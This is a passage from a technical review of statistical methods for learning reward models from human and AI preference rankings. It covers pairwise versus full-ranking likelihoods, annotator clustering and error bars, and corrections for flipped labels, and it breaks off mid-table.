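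In the population with two opposed camps, A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A, the all-pairs rule gives A, B and C equal rewards. Comparing only the winner with the rest gives B no wins, so its fitted reward falls without limit. B's reward rises without limit under a rule that compares only second place with third, because B then wins every comparison. Khetan and Oh's weights put B 0.69 ahead, twice its lead under the full likelihood. All of these rules would be consistent if Plackett–Luce held. A developer who splits rankings because they doubt Plackett–Luce should therefore use every pair, with equal weights within each ranking.

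A biased rule may still have a smaller error than an unbiased one on a small dataset. Khetan and Oh simulated users who revealed only which items held eight randomly chosen positions in a ranked list of 128. They compared their method with one that used the same number of pairs, picked at random from those implied by the partial ranking. The second method is inconsistent because the outcome affects which pairs the partial ranking implies. With few users it still had the smaller error because its variance was lower, but adding users reduced only the variance and not the bias.

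### Pairs against full rankings in simulation

When rankings come from the Plackett–Luce model itself, the full likelihood is more accurate than the pairwise one, usually by a small margin. Zhu and colleagues tested their efficiency theorem on 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, with rewards that depended on three random features. Both estimates converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses. The equal-reward calculation predicts the same pattern.

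In one of Han and Xu's designs, with 200 items ranked in groups of three to six, the typical standard deviation of an estimated reward was 0.124 for the full likelihood, 0.131 for all pairs, 0.159 for a likelihood that used only the top two places, and 0.220 for one that used only the winner. Matching the full likelihood's precision would take about 12% more rankings with all pairs, 64% more with the top two places, and more than three times as many with the winner alone. Confidence intervals from all four methods contained the true value about 95% of the time. In a separate experiment, Han and Xu recorded the largest error across all the items, and it was smaller for the pairwise fit than for the full likelihood in roughly one run in five. One dataset is therefore a poor guide to which method is better, even when the full likelihood has the right model.

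Zhao and Xia ran 50,000 trials with rankings of ten items, whose rewards were spread over a range of 5. They compared three methods:

- pairs with Khetan and Oh's weights
- the same pairs refitted with extra weight on items whose first-round rewards were close
- two rounds of an algorithm by Maystre and Grossglauser that approximates the full-likelihood estimate

With many rankings, accuracy and running time both increased from the first method to the refitted pairs to the last method. The refit divides each pair's weight by the estimated gap plus 4, a rule of thumb used because nobody knows an efficient way to compute the best weights. Computing them exactly requires averaging over every possible ranking, and ten items have 3.6 million.

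*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) studies a harder problem, where every user has different tastes. It arranges the rewards in a table of users by items and assumes that a few hidden factors explain most of the table. As rankings get longer, the error bounds it proves for the two methods shrink at nearly the same rate. In simulations with 50 items, both errors fell as the theory predicts, but the pairwise error was again larger throughout.

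### Results on real judgments

The full likelihood's advantage mostly disappears on data that Plackett–Luce did not generate. Negahban and colleagues took continuous ratings of 100 jokes from each of 7,200 people, turned them into rankings, and held back some of the jokes for testing. For most training set sizes, the pairwise and full-ranking fits predicted the held-out rankings about equally well. The full likelihood had done better in their simulations, so the most likely explanation is that the joke ratings do not follow Plackett–Luce closely enough for its formula to help.

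The cleanest recent comparison is in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, where Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by task progress. They fitted reward models to whole rankings with Plackett–Luce and to all the pairs within each ranking with Bradley–Terry. Both versions used the same ranking sizes, number of AI calls and random sampling of images, so only the objective differed.

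The two performed about equally well. One or the other had the highest success rate among the preference-based methods in two of the three tasks, and the best Plackett–Luce setting reached 86%. The researchers stress that in every task at least one ranking size matched or beat the alternatives, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method with three settings has three chances to do well in each task, while the ordinary pairwise baselines had one.

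According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved that longer rankings improve sample efficiency under Plackett–Luce if the learner chooses informative responses to compare. Earlier analyses, including that of Zhu and colleagues, had not shown this improvement. But when Lee, Yi and Oh used the same rankings with the Plackett–Luce and pairwise objectives in their experiments, the pairwise objective took less computation and performed better.

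Tang and Feng report the opposite for language models. They extended DPO to learn from an annotator's single best choice or top few choices, and trained versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their methods consistently beat the pairwise baselines on prompts like those in training and on the public benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

This is hard to credit to the ranking format alone, because Tang and Feng also changed the choice model. One of their two versions uses Plackett–Luce, and the other, which they single out for its strong results, uses a Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the further they are from a central one. The Mallows version's training objective is a weighted sum over pairs. For a top-k list, it compares each listed response with the next one down, and the last listed response with everything unlisted. It also replaces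 the logarithmic loss with a bounded one, so a single surprising comparison cannot dominate. Tang and Feng found that this version also did well on ordinary pairs, which have no joint structure to preserve.

Another theoretical argument for full rankings, separate from variance, concerns sensitivity to small changes in preference probabilities. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. Bradley–Terry then implies that A and C are even. If A's rate against B rises to 99.9%, the model implies that A beats C 91% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli, whose work *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also summarises, found that both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce have this weakness when preferences are nearly certain, but proved that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive. This could matter for AI judges that hardly ever change their verdicts.

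### Why the comparisons disagree

With lists of five nearly equal responses, fitting the full likelihood should take about 8% fewer rankings than fitting pairs for the same precision. A large gap between two trained models, in either direction, probably has a cause other than statistical efficiency.

One candidate is the size of the training steps. At equal rewards, the full likelihood for five ranked responses has a curvature of 0.68. Summing the ten pairs gives 1.25, and averaging them gives 0.125. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the pairwise model would therefore learn nearly twice as fast as the full-likelihood model if the pairs are summed, or about five times more slowly if they are averaged. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the loss, but the factor still changes the relative strength of any penalty on large weights or rewards. Negahban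 and colleagues used a penalty about four times as strong for the full rankings as for the pairs. If both methods used settings chosen for one of them, part of the measured difference would come from the settings.

Whether pairs are faster or slower than full rankings depends on which step the researchers timed. Negahban and colleagues found pairs slower because the gradient for k items takes time proportional to k² instead of k. That matters for long lists and simple models. A neural reward model spends nearly all its time reading the responses, and it needs to score each response only once if the ranking's pairs stay in the same batch. Han and Xu found pairs about 50 times faster in the design with 200 items (0.9 seconds against 48), but they timed the calculation of standard errors, not the fitting of the rewards.

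Pairs save the most computation when annotators leave ties. Khetan and Oh consider a user who reveals only which item is in position p and which items are above it. The Plackett–Luce probability of this answer is a sum over every possible order of the items above, which is about 3.6 million terms for ten items. The pairwise objective replaces this sum with one comparison for each item below position p, but its guaranteed error is larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of about p.

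However, developers can avoid the long sum. Plackett–Luce is equivalent to a race in which each item finishes after a random time that is shorter on average for stronger items, and Khetan and Oh themselves describe this version of the model. Given the finishing time of the item in position p, the other items' times are independent, so the sum of millions of terms reduces to a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate quickly. For rankings with ties, a developer who trusts Plackett–Luce can keep the full likelihood with little extra computation.

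## Weights and error bars when judgments share an annotator or a prompt

Keeping every pair from every ranking avoids the bias from selecting pairs, but the rankings are not independent. One annotator may supply hundreds of them, and several annotators may judge the same prompt. This clustering does not make the pairwise objective inconsistent if the number of clusters grows with the data, but it affects how much to trust the fitted rewards and how much weight each judgment should get.

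### Correlated noise and shared bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate two effects of shared working conditions. If stress makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more comforting of two responses, and they make a fifth of their judgments under stress, a pair that should split 50/50 splits 53/47, and the fitted reward gap converges to 0.12 instead of 0. This bias is the same size whether or not the annotators' moods are correlated, and collecting more labels under the same conditions only narrows the error bars around the wrong value. Choosing different pieces for the objective doesn't help either, because every comparison already contains the shift.

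Correlation between labels makes the estimate vary more from dataset to dataset but does not bias it. For example, if 1,000 annotators work in five teams of 200, give one label each, and have a correlation of 0.1 within teams, their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The same influence can be a bias in one dataset and noise in another. If a single vendor supplies all the annotators, any effect of its pay or training falls on every label, and nothing in the data reveals it. With twenty vendors, the differences between them show how large such effects are. Error bars can therefore cover only the influences that vary within the dataset. (The stress example is hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference ranking.)

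### What another label from the same annotator adds

The figure of 48 comes from the *design effect*, the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all labels were independent. For m labels per annotator with correlation ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

the same formula as for correlated pairs within a ranking. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05 it is 5.95, so 10,000 labels from 100 annotators carry the information of about 1,700. Doubling the number of labels per annotator raises this only to about 1,800, while doubling the number of annotators raises it to about 3,400. However many labels one annotator gives, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, or 20, independent ones.

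A correlation of 0.05 is not extreme, since it arises if annotators' rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In the earlier example, where a fifth of annotators strongly favoured long responses, ρ is 0.16, which gives a design effect of 17 when each annotator supplies 100 labels.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the relevant ρ is the correlation between gradients, which can differ from the correlation between labels, so ρ depends on the parameter. If an annotator likes long responses, nearly all of their labels push the coefficient for length in the same direction, but the same labels may push the coefficient for another feature, such as correct French, in unrelated directions. This is why the variance corrections in the clothing study ranged from 3 to 954 for coefficients fitted to the same ratings.

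Small correlations also matter more as clusters grow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, reports a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. If they shared the work evenly, each ranked responses to about 800 prompts, and a correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 9.

### How correlated preference labels are

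Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. The nearest evidence comes from human comparisons of finished models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students judged 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from an older or non-reasoning model. One student chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time, and another chose it 36.7% of the time.

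The median variance between annotators was 0.38 on the log-odds scale, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 between two votes by the same person. With 20 votes per person, as in each of the study's three match-ups, the design effect from annotators is about 2.5, and with 800 it would be about 65. These estimates are rough because they come from only seven people, and tastes in fiction probably differ more than judgments of things such as factual answers.

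AI judges are easier to measure, usually by how often different judges make the same mistakes on the same pair. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges on 1,133 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The ten provide as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, and any number of similar judges would provide less than five independent ones. Mixing model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges from seven model families provide as much evidence as about two independent judges on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

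*RoPoLL* (2026) gives even lower figures. Its correlations between judges are 0.49 on two HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, so any number of judges is worth at most about 2.0 independent judges on the HelpSteer datasets and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found its ten judges worth 3.36 on UltraFeedback. The figures probably differ because *RoPoLL* appears to correlate the judges' scores, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* correlates their errors. Two accurate judges give similar scores because they both recognise good responses, and this agreement doesn't make either judge redundant.

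Repeated ratings from the same model add very little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

A developer with a budget of 10,000 AI labels therefore learns more from one label on each of 10,000 pairs than from ten labels on each of 1,000. Spreading the pairs over several judges is better than using one, because a single judge's general biases would affect the whole dataset.

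### Computing the error bars

The sandwich formula accounts for clustering by annotator as long as the analyst estimates J by summing each annotator's gradients and then squaring the sums. This also accounts for dependence between pairs from the same ranking, since each ranking comes from one annotator.

This estimate of J works poorly with few clusters. The gradients add up to zero at the fitted parameters, so a dataset with one annotator would give an estimate of zero, and a handful of annotators usually gives one that is too small. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on few or very unequal clusters may reject true hypotheses far more often than they should. For linear regression, they report that a cluster jackknife typically gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious. The jackknife refits the model leaving out one cluster at a time and measures how much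 the estimates change. In simulations for *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), they found that jackknife-based methods could be much more reliable than the usual ones when clusters are few or very unequal. When each refit takes a lot of compute, Varin and colleagues suggest replacing it with a single Newton step from the full estimate.

The analyst can also use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole annotators at random with replacement, refits the model to their labels (counting an annotator drawn twice as two people), and repeats this many times. The spread of the estimates gives the error bars. Resampling single labels instead would ignore the dependence between labels from the same annotator and give the error bars for independent data.

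*Video2World* (2026) applies the method to a Bradley–Terry model with ten ratings fitted to 243 human judgments. The clusters are 39 source videos. The judgments came from 37 of them, and the other two drew only "unable to judge" responses. Each of the 2,000 replicates draws 39 videos with replacement from all 39 and refits all ten ratings. This accounts for differences between videos, but not for the tastes of raters who judged several of them.

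### When annotators and prompts cross

Annotators and prompts are usually crossed, because each annotator sees many prompts and several annotators may see the same prompt. Two-way clustering adds the estimates of J from annotator totals and from prompt totals, then subtracts the estimate from totals for each annotator–prompt combination. The subtraction is necessary because the first two estimates both count the pairs of labels that share an annotator and a prompt. With few clusters, the estimated variance can be negative, in which case the larger of the two one-way estimates is a sensible fallback.

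*Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses two-way clustering in a study where language models answered up to 116 survey questions for each of up to 2,700 biographical profiles. Clustering doesn't change the coefficients, but here it widened the error bars. The large effects of ideology remained significant, while several small effects of race and age did not.

If each annotator gives m labels with correlation ρ, and each response pair receives k labels with correlation τ, the design effect is

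1 + (m − 1)ρ + (k − 1)τ.

The two correlations have different causes. Annotators' deviations from the reward model's predicted probability for a pair are correlated only when that probability is wrong, so τ measures how badly the reward function fits individual prompts. Three labels per pair add only 0.6 to the design effect even at τ = 0.3, while 100 labels per annotator add 4.95 at ρ = 0.05.

The story comparisons show that allowing for only one kind of cluster can overstate how many results are significant. There were 18 results, covering six questions for each of three match-ups, and each was based on 140 votes. When the researchers resampled story pairs, 10 of the 18 differed significantly from 50%. Only 5 did when they resampled annotators, and a model with random effects for both also gave 5. On overall preference, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the samples of story pairs.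 But at GPT-5's automatic reasoning setting, the interval that allows for both kinds of cluster runs from 43.4% to 77.5%, about twice as wide as it would be if the votes were independent.

Prompts on the same theme may form larger clusters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured annotators' inconsistency in two datasets. In one of them, PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators.

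### Error bars for a neural network

Since H is too large to invert for a whole network, the simplest approach is to freeze the network and apply the sandwich formula to the last layer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for rewards in this setting, with an extra term for how reliably each annotator picks the better response. It uses the intervals for a cautious form of best-of-N sampling, which keeps the response with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest score.

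Their formula assumes independent comparisons. With a design effect of 5.95, the correct intervals would be 2.4 times as wide as the formula gives. Because the design effect differs between features, the correction could also change which response has the highest lower limit. Clustering adds little work, because it only requires summing each annotator's last-layer gradients. But last-layer intervals omit uncertainty about the frozen features.

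An ensemble estimates uncertainty across the whole network but requires training it several times. If every copy trains on the same labels with a different random seed, disagreement among the copies reflects the seeds and doesn't show what other annotators would have chosen. Training each copy on labels from its own random draw of annotators takes no more compute and makes the ensemble a small cluster bootstrap.

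InstructGPT's developers divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, with three seeds each. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%, so they had learned a little that was particular to their own annotators. The same models could also supply a jackknife error bar for any reward gap. Averaging the gap over seeds gives one value for each held-out group, and the estimated variance is 4/5 of the sum of the five values' squared deviations from their mean. With only five groups, this estimate would be rough.

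*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It trains the network briefly, finds a few directions that capture most of the movement in the network's parameters, and tracks uncertainty only in those directions. In simulated control tasks, this was much faster than training an ensemble and at least as well calibrated. However, the method treats each new label as independent evidence, so a long run of labels from one annotator would make the model overconfident. Dividing each label's weight by an estimated design effect would be a crude correction.

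### How much each annotator should count

Correlation also affects the best weights. Suppose the clusters are independent and there is one parameter. Cluster c has curvature h and design effect D, so its summed gradient has variance hD. If every label in the cluster gets weight w, the estimate's variance is

Σ w²hD / (Σ wh)²,

summed over clusters. It is smallest when w is proportional to 1/D, so labels should count in inverse proportion to the design effect of their cluster. For an annotator with m labels, that means a weight of 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) per label. Labels count equally if ρ is zero, and annotators count almost equally if ρ is large.

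The gain from reweighting can be substantial when some annotators label far more than others. Suppose ten annotators give 1,000 labels each and a hundred give 10 each, with ρ = 0.05. With equal weights, the 11,000 labels are worth about 240 independent ones. Discarding the ten prolific annotators would raise this to about 690, and the best weights raise it to about 890. These weights suit a parameter such as the taste for length. Using them for a feature on which an annotator's labels are nearly independent would discard most of the evidence.

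Joe and Lee studied the problem for pairwise likelihood in *On weighting of bivariate margins in pairwise likelihood* (2009). A cluster of n measurements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so large clusters dominate when all pairs have equal weight. As Varin and colleagues report, a weight of 1/(n − 1) per pair suits clusters whose measurements are close to independent, because each measurement then counts about once. When the measurements are very strongly dependent, a cluster holds little more information than one measurement, and the best weight per pair is 1/(n(n − 1)), which gives every cluster the same total weight.

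Joe and Lee recommend the weight 1/[(n − 1)(1 + 0.5(n − 1))] as a compromise. They also found that weighting improves estimates of means, but equal weights can be better for parameters that describe the dependence.

Weights can change the estimate as well as its precision when the number of labels in a cluster is related to their content. Visser and Datta (2026) show in *Estimating Association Between Paired Outcomes in Clustered Data with Informative Subgroup Size* that this relationship can distort estimates, and they propose weights based on the inverse of cluster size. If the ten prolific annotators above choose the longer response 60% of the time and the other hundred choose it 40% of the time, the longer response wins 58% of the vote when each label counts equally and 42% when each annotator counts equally. The right figure depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn.

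### InstructGPT's batches and weights

InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers at first shuffled all the resulting comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. In a ranking of nine, each response takes part in eight comparisons, so one pass could use it in eight updates. The developers then put all the comparisons for a prompt into one batch element, and accuracy and log loss on validation data both improved. The network also had to process each response only once, which by their count reduced the forward passes for nine responses from 36 to 9.

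Batching solved a problem with optimisation, but it left the comparisons in the objective as correlated as before, so it would not have corrected error bars calculated from the curvature.

The developers also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, so that every prompt had the same total weight. Under the rule for clusters, the best weight per pair is instead proportional to 1/(K + 1), because at equal rewards a ranking split into all its pairs has a design effect of (K + 1)/3. A pair from a ranking of four should therefore count twice as much as a pair from a ranking of nine, but under InstructGPT's weights it counts six times as much.

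The table shows the loss of precision for a reward that is linear in features of the responses, when the true rewards are nearly equal and the features vary equally in rankings of every length. Precision is the inverse of the variance, relative to its value under the best weights.

| Weight per pair | Weight for K = 4 ÷ weight for K = 9 | Precision: half K = 4, half K = 9 | Precision: K from 4 to 9 equally common |
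|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1/(K + 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/(K − 1) | 2.7 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2/(K(K − 1)), as in InstructGPT | 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In this idealised case, InstructGPT's weights do worse than no weights. They are proportional to the weights that Joe and Lee found best under very strong dependence, but the dependence here is weaker. When the responses in a ranking are equally good, two comparisons that share a response have a correlation of magnitude only 1/3.

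But real rankings have other sources of dependence. For example, the reward for a feature such as length may vary from prompt to prompt. All the pairs in a ranking then share that prompt's deviation from the average, which adds more to the design effect as the number of pairs grows. If the reward for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the best ratio between the weights for rankings of four and nine responses rises from 2 to about 4.6. As the variation grows, the ratio approaches InstructGPT's 6.

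A developer can check which case applies by dividing the variance of the summed gradients by the curvature, separately for rankings of each length. The inverse of this ratio is the best weight for the parameter in question, as long as different rankings are independent.

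## What wrong labels do to each objective

Careful weights and error bars cannot correct a wrong label, such as one from an annotator who clicks the wrong button, and neither can splitting rankings into pairs.

A surprising label need not be wrong, though. Under Bradley–Terry, a response with a reward lead of 1 loses 27% of its comparisons, and the fit needs those losses to estimate the lead. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how much harm this ordinary noise does. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 300,000 pairs of responses, and each label was drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probability instead of always recording the higher-scoring response as the winner. This changed 33.6% of the labels. Smaller reward models trained on the noisy labels improved with more data in much the same way as without the noise, although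 they seemed to need more comparisons to reach the same performance. Bradley–Terry allows for such upsets, but not for labels that record the opposite of what the annotator chose.

### Random flips shrink large gaps most

Suppose some fault reverses each label with the same probability ε. If A really wins with probability p, the dataset shows it winning with probability

q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε,

and a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces q. With 20% flips, the results are as follows.

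| True gap | True win rate | Recorded win rate | Fitted gap | Information left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 31% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 19% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 4% |

The recorded win rate cannot exceed 80%, so the fitted gap cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, however large the true gap is. The last column shows the information in a recorded label as a share of that in a correct one, for an analyst who knows the flip rate. At equal rewards the share is (1 − 2ε)² = 36%, so the analyst needs 2.8 times as many labels. Pairs with a large reward gap lose nearly all their information, because the size of the gap can only be estimated from how rarely the lower-reward response wins, and most of its recorded wins are now mistakes.

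A flip rate below 50% never reverses the order of two responses that annotators compare directly, but it can reverse the order of two that are linked only through comparisons with other responses. Suppose A's true reward is 5 above C's, B's is 2 above D's, and D's is 2 above C's, and annotators make only those three comparisons. The fit puts A 1.36 above C and B 0.99 + 0.99 ≈ 1.97 above C, so B comes out 0.61 above A when it is really 1 below. A linear reward model avoids this if the differences in features between responses follow a Gaussian distribution, because all the coefficients then shrink by the same factor and the responses stay in the same order.

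In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained neural reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for that model, and 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. Under the formula for q, very small gaps halve at 25% and a gap of 4 halves at about 10%. The 16% result falls within this range, but the 33% result is above it, perhaps because the larger model's training ended before its gaps reached full size.

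Accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of damage because it depends only on which response scores higher. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that accuracy on RewardBench fell modestly, from 0.843 to 0.757, when half the training labels were random, which is equivalent to flipping a quarter of them.

Wu then used the damaged models for best-of-N sampling with up to 64 candidates, and graded their choices with a model trained on the original labels. The improvement over a random choice shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Every damaged model still gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates rose, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady progress.

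In another of Wu's experiments, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what the model learns. In a linear reward model with Gaussian features, however, swapping the 30% with the largest gaps would invert the fitted reward, and swapping the closest 30% would barely matter. Until someone explains the difference, the result is weak grounds for checking only the close pairs.

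### Putting the flip rate into the likelihood

An analyst who knows the flip rate can include it in the model, so that the probability of recording A over B is

(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d).

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares several popular corrections with this exact likelihood. If the true gap is 2 and ε is correct, the estimate converges to 2.

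The correction can fail badly if ε, the assumed flip rate, is wrong. Suppose the analyst assumes 20% flips when the true rate is 10%. If the true reward gap between two responses is 2, the better one wins 80.5% of the recorded comparisons. The analyst's model cannot produce a win rate above 80%, so the fitted gap grows without limit. The same happens for every true gap above 1.95. Smaller gaps are overestimated, so a true gap of 1 is fitted as 1.44. Assuming too few flips is less harmful. If the true rate is 20% and the analyst assumes 10%, a gap of 2 is fitted as 1.30, which is still closer than the 0.99 from no correction.

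Even when the assumed flip rate is correct, the estimated reward gap can be infinite if there are few labels. Suppose annotators compare two responses 20 times, the true gap is 2, and 20% of labels are flipped. The estimate is infinite if the better response wins at least 80% of the recorded comparisons, which happens in about a third of datasets. Without flips, the estimate is infinite only if the better response wins all 20, which happens about 8% of the time. A penalty on large rewards keeps the estimate finite, but the size of the estimated gap then depends on the penalty.

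Estimating the flip rate requires several linked pairs, because in a single pair a small gap with no flips gives the same win rate as a large gap with many. Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. With 20% of labels flipped, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each. Bradley–Terry would infer that A beats C 88% of the time, but the observed rate would be 79%. This shortfall identifies the flip rate only if the logistic curve is right, since a curve that levels off early would produce the same numbers without any flips. Test questions with obvious answers give more direct evidence, although annotators may make more mistakes on hard questions.

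Published estimates of label noise vary too much to use with confidence. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector on five public datasets and got noise rates of 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, each label would carry about 0.2% of the information in a clean label when the two responses have equal rewards. More likely, the detector also counts differences of taste and genuine wins by the lower-reward response as errors. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won, so if the detector examined responses one at a time, as the rest of the study does, a good response that lost to a better one would look like an error.

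### Losses that limit the damage

Most alternatives change the loss function instead of the probability model. In the table, every method that needs a flip rate uses 20%, and d is the recorded winner's fitted reward minus the loser's. The third column gives the fitted gap when the true gap is 2 and 20% of labels are flipped. The last column gives the size of the gradient from one label that contradicts a fitted gap of 4.

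| Method | Loss | Fitted gap | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Unbiased correction | [−0.8 log σ(d) + 0.2 log σ(−d)] / 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| Exact likelihood | −log[0.8σ(d) + 0.2σ(−d)] | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid loss | σ(−d) | no limit | 0.02 |

Label smoothing trains the model to predict an 80% chance for each recorded winner instead of certainty. It is useful for limiting overconfidence. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a large network can memorise that label by pushing the reward gap towards infinity, but smoothing stops the gap at 1.39. Flipped labels also shrink the gap, so smoothing adds to their effect rather than correcting it, although people often present it as a remedy.

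Afsharrad and colleagues describe a variant that sets the target by the strength of the preference, for example 95% for the strongest of four grades, then 85%, 75% and 65% for the others. If annotators always agreed, these targets would produce reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the choice of percentages also sets the scale of the rewards.

The unbiased correction, which Chowdhury and co-authors applied to DPO in 2024, subtracts a fraction of the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the loss on clean labels, but only if the assumed flip rate is right. If the assumed rate is too high, the correction fails in the same way as the exact likelihood. It also increases the gradient from each wrong label and relies on the other labels to cancel the error. Even a label that the model already fits perfectly keeps pushing the gap wider, with a gradient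 whose size never falls below 1/3. That is risky for a network that sees each pair once.

The exact likelihood handles single errors much better. When the model assigns a high probability to A being better but the label favours B, a flipped label is by far the likelier explanation, so the label has almost no effect on the fit.

The sigmoid loss can be used without knowing the flip rate ε. It is *symmetric*, meaning the losses for a label and its opposite always sum to the same constant. Random flips therefore multiply the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, and neither change moves the minimum. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds a training method on this property. It also proves that flips whose rate depends on the label's direction are equivalent to flips whose rate does not. This makes sense for pairs because the order of the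 two responses is arbitrary, and shuffling it averages the two rates.

The sigmoid loss discards information about the size of reward gaps. For any pair that A wins more than half the time, the loss is lowest at an infinite gap, so a 51% favourite and a 99% favourite get the same gap unless the network's smoothness or a penalty keeps them apart. The paper proves that such losses still improve the policy because they get the order right, but the size of the gaps also matters for RLHF with a penalty on drifting from the starting model. The loss is also not convex, and if the model ranks a pair wrongly early in training, a correct label may produce too small a gradient to fix the error.

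### Finding the wrong labels

Another approach is to identify the wrong labels and remove or reverse them. Luo and colleagues calculate how well this can work with one label per pair. When flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible rule misclassifies a share 1/(1 + exp|d|) of the labels, even if the analyst knows the true gap d. That share is 12% for a gap of 2 and 27% for a gap of 1. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. At that gap, a careful annotator would prefer the worse response about once in 10,000 tries.

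With ordinary reward gaps, many of the labels that go against the favourite are genuine. If 20% of all labels are flipped, flips make up 65% of the labels against the favourite at a gap of 2, but only 40% at a gap of 1. Deleting every label against the favourite would make its fitted lead infinite, which is an extreme form of the bias from selecting pairs by their outcome.

Luo and colleagues' own method is more gradual. It gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means trusting the label, 1/2 ignoring it and 0 reversing it. Because unrestricted weights could fit any dataset, a penalty keeps each weight at exactly 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, lowers the weights of the most contradicted labels, refits and repeats. It provably finds the detectable flips even when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong,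 provided that the first fit points in roughly the right direction and the true gaps grow faster than log n. Because of the condition on the gaps, the guarantee covers only annotators who hardly ever disagree by chance.

When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Repairing flips alone would not be expected to beat clean training, so the weights are probably also suppressing genuine upsets, where an annotator really did prefer the response that usually loses. This makes the model's preferences more one-sided than the annotators'. That may help a language model's win rate, but it is a flaw if the rewards are meant to reproduce how often people prefer each response.

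SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, filters labels by comparing each one with the model's predictions for similar responses. It matches labelled responses to predictions in the way that minimizes total mismatch, which is greater if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. It leaves a set share of the data unmatched and trains on the rest. Pan and colleagues turned ratings of single responses into good-or-bad labels, flipped 20% of the training labels, and tested on clean ones. The table gives the mean squared error.

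| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
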